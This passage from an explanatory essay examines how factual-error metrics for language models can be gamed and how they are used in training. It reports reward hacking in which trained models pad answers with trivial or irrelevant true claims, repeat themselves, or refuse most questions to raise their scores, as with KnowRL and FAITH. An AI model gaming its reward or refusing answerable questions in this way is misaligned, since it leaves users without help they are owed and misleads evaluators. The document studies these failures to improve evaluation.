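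The chance of believing an error may depend on the error rate. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate systems encourage trust, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose a system gets 10% of its claims wrong, and users check half of the claims and catch every error in that half. They believe 5 false claims in every 100. If a new version gets only 5% wrong and users stop checking, they still believe 5 false claims in every 100. The claim error rate has halved but the harm has not fallen, although users save the time they used to spend checking.

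Users can reasonably stop checking claims when the error rate is low enough. If a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, and a missed error wastes an hour, checking a claim prevents an average of 2.7 minutes of wasted time when 5% of claims are wrong, but only 1.1 minutes when 2% are wrong, which is less time than the check takes.

### Error rates and measured outcomes

The clinical studies by Asgari, Taylor, Wu and their colleagues rate the harm an error could do, but don't follow patients to find out whether harm occurred. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

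A model's error rate can be a poor guide to how well its users will do. Gringras cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models tested alone identified the medical condition correctly 94.9% of the time, an error rate of about 5%, but people who used them did no better than a control group.

In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Their plans were better with AI, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations, and their plans scored below those of leading models working alone. The study assessed the quality of written plans, so it didn't measure how much patients would have benefited. It suggests that the chance of a user acting on a claim is well below 100% even when the claim is correct and useful.

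Neither trial compared denominators. To do that, researchers could record the tokens, claims and errors in each response, then observe how users acted on it and what harm resulted. The error rate that best predicted harm would be the best one for that use, and it might differ for patients, programmers and lawyers.

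## How changing length can improve a rate without improving the system

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer with ten sentences and two claims per sentence. Two of the 20 claims are false, and they are in different sentences. Each row of the table makes one change to this answer.

| Change | Errors per 1,000 tokens | Sentences with an error | Claim error rate | Errors in the response | Response has an error | True claims |
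|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 20% | 10% | 2 | Yes | 18 |
| Add ten sentences (500 tokens) without claims | 2.0 | 10% | 10% | 2 | Yes | 18 |
| Add 20 trivial true claims (200 tokens, ten sentences) | 2.9 | 10% | 5% | 2 | Yes | 38 |
| Split every sentence in two | 4.0 | 10% | 10% | 2 | Yes | 18 |
| Keep only the five safest claims | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | No | 5 |
| Refuse to answer | 0 | 0% | Undefined | 0 | No | 0 |
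| Add 20 obscure claims, four of them false (500 tokens, ten sentences) | 6.0 | 30% | 15% | 6 | Yes | 34 |

Padding, adding trivial claims and splitting sentences each improve at least one rate without correcting any errors. Keeping only the safest claims removes the two errors, if they were among the claims the model was least sure of, but it also removes 13 true claims. Conformal filtering deliberately discards some true claims in the same way to remove errors.

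The last row shows the weakness of the response error rate. The answer already contained an error, so four more don't change the rate. Extra claims can also have little effect on the expected rate, because it saturates. If 10% of claims are false and errors are independent, going from 20 claims to 40 doubles the expected number of errors but raises the response error rate by only 11 points. Training a model on this rate would therefore do little to make it careful with difficult prompts, where at least one error is nearly certain.

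### Training a model on factual precision

These changes matter most when a model is trained on the rate. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a higher reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on VeriScore. They report that a model rewarded only for factual precision can learn to write much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than 50. They saw a similar loss of detail when they instead had the model write ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Its claim error rate fell from 55% to 44%, but its supported claims per answer also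 fell, from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model to reason before answering, so the choice of precise answers may not explain the whole drop.

Their second concern was irrelevance. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

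Reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *W*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to factual precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and relevance. The table shows results for different weights, averaged over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

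| Reward | Claim error rate | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.3% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.9% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 33.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

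The reward that led to the lowest claim error rate also led to the least preferred answers. Chen and colleagues found that those answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

The precision reward didn't shorten the answers here, possibly because of the 1 in its denominator. An answer whose only claim is true gets 1/2 from that part of the reward, while an answer with 50 claims, all true, gets 50/51.

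The number of unsupported claims fell by more than half under the precision reward, which padding with true claims can't explain. The model either became more accurate or replaced risky claims with safe ones. The win rate is the only evidence in the table that can help distinguish these two explanations, and it is based on GPT-4o's preferences, which no human checked.

### True claims that don't answer the question

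Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran five factuality training methods, including Chen and colleagues'. They call a supported but irrelevant claim *filler*. In one example, a model trained with the precision part of the reward was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward.

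When Amatya and colleagues included the relevance part of the reward, which can add at most 0.1, the reward also rose with the number of filler claims. This shows that adding filler raises the reward, but not that training made filler more common. Counting only relevant claims as supported lowered factual precision on biographies by 6.8 percentage points for the untrained model and by 4.1 for the trained one. On more general questions, precision fell by 12.7 points for the untrained model and by 15.3 for the trained one. The rerun used only about a tenth of the original training, which may have been too little for the model to learn to add filler.

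Another of the five methods, FAITH, trains on questions with short answers, and it cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Of the six models compared, FAITH had the lowest claim error rate on biographies, 62.6%, against 64.9% for the untrained model. That difference could be chance, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 12 to 0.4.

Most of FAITH's answers to the general questions made no claims. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a factual precision of zero, so FAITH's claim error rate was 89.9%. Leaving those answers out would lower the rate to 21.9%, below the untrained model's 38.2%, and move FAITH from last place to first.

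### Core: removing trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its factual precision by repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. To test how far this can go, they trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated statements.

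Core, their countermeasure, selects claims between extraction and fact-checking:

1. It checks that the extracted claims follow from the original text.
2. It compares each claim with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim's weight is −log *P*, where *P* is the estimated probability that the claim is true given a statement on the list. A claim that is certain has a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6.
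3. It chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.

The evaluator then calculates factual precision from the selected claims only.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2 appears far more accurate than a normal Mistral. With Core, the trivial and repetitive biographies all score below the normal ones.

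Core can also correct for an extractor that produces overlapping claims. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracts four such claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world". The last claim implies the others, so Core could keep only one of the four.

Surprising claims aren't always important, however. Core might exclude "call an ambulance if you have chest pain" as too obvious, but it would count a politician's shoe size. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and some of the claims it removed may have been useful. Jiang and colleagues say that Core can't prevent every manipulation and that it depends on the models that judge whether one claim implies another.

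Core can include a relevance check to remove filler, but relevance is hard to judge too. Amatya and colleagues compared a language model's relevance labels with their own hand labels on a sample of claims. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A filter based on the model's labels would remove many claims that do answer the question.

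### How F1@K rewards more claims

F1@K, the score that SAFE introduced, guards against answers that say too little. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, then:

Precision = *S* / *T*

Recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In F1@K, *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and a refusal scores 0. If *K* is 64, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.28 and an F1@K of 0.43. An answer with 64 supported claims out of 80 has an F1@K of 0.89, although its claim error rate is 20%, compared with 10% for the shorter answer.

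As long as *S* is no more than *K*, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.43, even a claim with a 22% chance of being supported raises it. If the 20-claim answer gains 44 guesses, of which 13 are supported, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.48, while its claim error rate rises from 10% to 52%.

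Adding 20 trivial but true claims to the original answer raises its F1@K even more, from 0.43 to 0.73. F1@K therefore removes the incentive to say little but strengthens the incentive to add filler, unless the evaluator removes filler before scoring.

The choice of *K* is another weakness. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they compare, so adding a wordy model can lower every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues calculated an F1@K of 0.442 with *K* = 5 and 0.331 with *K* = 29 for the same biographies by the untrained Llama model. When one more training run raised the median from 20 to 23, the only statistically significant gain for Chen and colleagues' method disappeared.

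Chen and colleagues call *K* "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. This avoids choosing *K*, but trivial claims raise that number too.

### Rewards for coverage and penalties for length

An evaluator can instead list what a good answer to each prompt should contain and measure how much of the list the answer covers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards of this kind. In their results, *precision* is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary.

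| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to original | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general rules added to the list | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage alone produced answers nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4, the grader, almost always preferred the original model's shorter answers. The two general rules, that every part of an answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct, made little difference. Including precision in the reward itself worked much better.

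To decide which sentences are necessary, Ryu and colleagues give each item on the list one point and divide it equally among the sentences that address the item. If two sentences address the same item, each gets half a point, so repetition earns no extra credit. But a true and useful sentence that matches nothing on the list gets no credit. The method therefore depends on a good list for every prompt, and language models wrote the lists in this experiment.

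A length penalty is simpler because it needs no list. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the most basic version, which subtracts a fixed or growing amount from the reward once an answer passes a threshold, such as 4,000 tokens. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a length penalty in its reward for long factual answers, and OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length after grading.

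These penalties discourage padding, but they also increase the incentive to keep only the safest claims. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) points out that they can also change which answers the model learns from. Many training methods make an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a group of four answers has quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.65. If the best answer is long and loses 0.7 points to the length penalty, the average falls to 0.475. Training then makes the best answer less likely and the two worst ones more likely, although the penalty didn't apply to them.

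### Refusals and the denominator

A model that declines a question can't answer it wrongly. The effect on its error rate depends on whether the evaluator divides wrong answers by all questions, attempted questions, or questions the model didn't answer correctly.

KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with a probability *p* of being correct earns an average of 3*p* − 1 points, so declining earns more when *p* is below two-thirds. The table shows how the published KnowRL model and the model it started from answered 500 difficult short questions. The counts of wrong answers and the rates are calculated from Amatya and colleagues' figures.

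| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 88.0% | 6.6% |
| Wrong answers / attempted questions | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 89.6% | 6.6% |

The model improves on all three rates while answering fewer questions correctly. The change may still help someone who would act on a wrong answer, because the model gives 407 fewer wrong answers. But KnowRL reports accuracy on attempted questions, which rose from 2.0% to 5.7% in this test and leaves out the 465 refusals.

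The reward leads to mass refusal under some training settings but not others. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with KnowRL's published settings, it refused 0.2% of questions near the end of training. With other settings, refusal rates were 97% or more.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) recommends always reading accuracy on attempted questions together with *coverage*, which in that paper means the share of questions the model attempted. Vectara takes this approach on its hallucination leaderboard. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles, and a detection program checks whether each summary contains a hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only the articles a model summarized, but Vectara also reports each model's answer rate and average summary length.

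Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. This limits the benefit of refusing but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles. If it could recognize five of those and decline them, its hallucination rate would fall from 10% to 5.3% (5/95), and it would still meet the 95% cutoff. Summary length also matters because each summary counts once regardless of its length, so a shorter one has fewer chances to include a hallucination. Vectara's prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum.

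#### High accuracy and a high hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test leaves correct answers out of the denominator of its hallucination rate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model had the test's highest accuracy, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can combine it with the hallucination rate to estimate how often each model was right and wrong. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

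| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 50% | 55% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 is worst by every measure of wrong answers, but the size of the gap varies. Its hallucination rate is 2.4 times Claude Opus 4.7's, its share of wrong answers across all questions is 1.9 times as high, and its share across the questions it attempted is 1.3 times as high.

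The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model gets wrong divided by the number it either gets wrong or declines. A model can therefore raise its rate by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

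A model can also get a low rate while knowing very little. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The net score is harder to improve by refusing, because a model that refuses everything gets 0. But Jackson and colleagues note that when the test was new, a score of 0 would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

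On the current test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model is again not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly, but its net score of 46 implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions for this version, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from April.

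An answer rate misses most of what a model leaves out of long answers. A biography that omits a difficult period of someone's life still counts as an answer, and so does a biography of a garden designer that only describes garden designers in general.

### Colonoscopy and the first polyp

Medicine has a similar problem with colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. Like the response error rate, it counts an examination only once, however many adenomas the doctor finds. This has raised concern about "one and done" examinations, in which a doctor searches less carefully after finding the first adenoma.

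Suppose two doctors each perform colonoscopies on 100 similar patients and find adenomas in 40 of them. One finds 50 adenomas in total and the other finds 80. Both have a detection rate of 40%, but the first finds 0.5 adenomas per colonoscopy and the second finds 0.8.

The detection rate is still a useful measure. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley et al., 2014) studied about 315,000 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a patient developing cancer before the next examination was due.

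Wang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Adenoma detection rate is necessary but insufficient for distinguishing high versus low endoscopist performance* that evaluators should also count the adenomas found after the first. In a randomized trial by Repici and colleagues (2020), software that highlighted possible polyps raised the detection rate by 36%, from 40.4% to 54.8%. It raised the number of adenomas per colonoscopy by 51%, from 0.71 to 1.07, so the detection rate alone would have understated the effect.

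Counting every adenoma requires a laboratory to examine each polyp separately. It also gives doctors an incentive to remove tiny growths that might never have caused harm, much as a model can raise its factual precision by adding trivial claims. The trial measured only what doctors found during the examination. To show that the full count is the better measure, researchers would have to follow patients for years, as Corley and colleagues did, and find that it predicts cancer better than the detection rate does.
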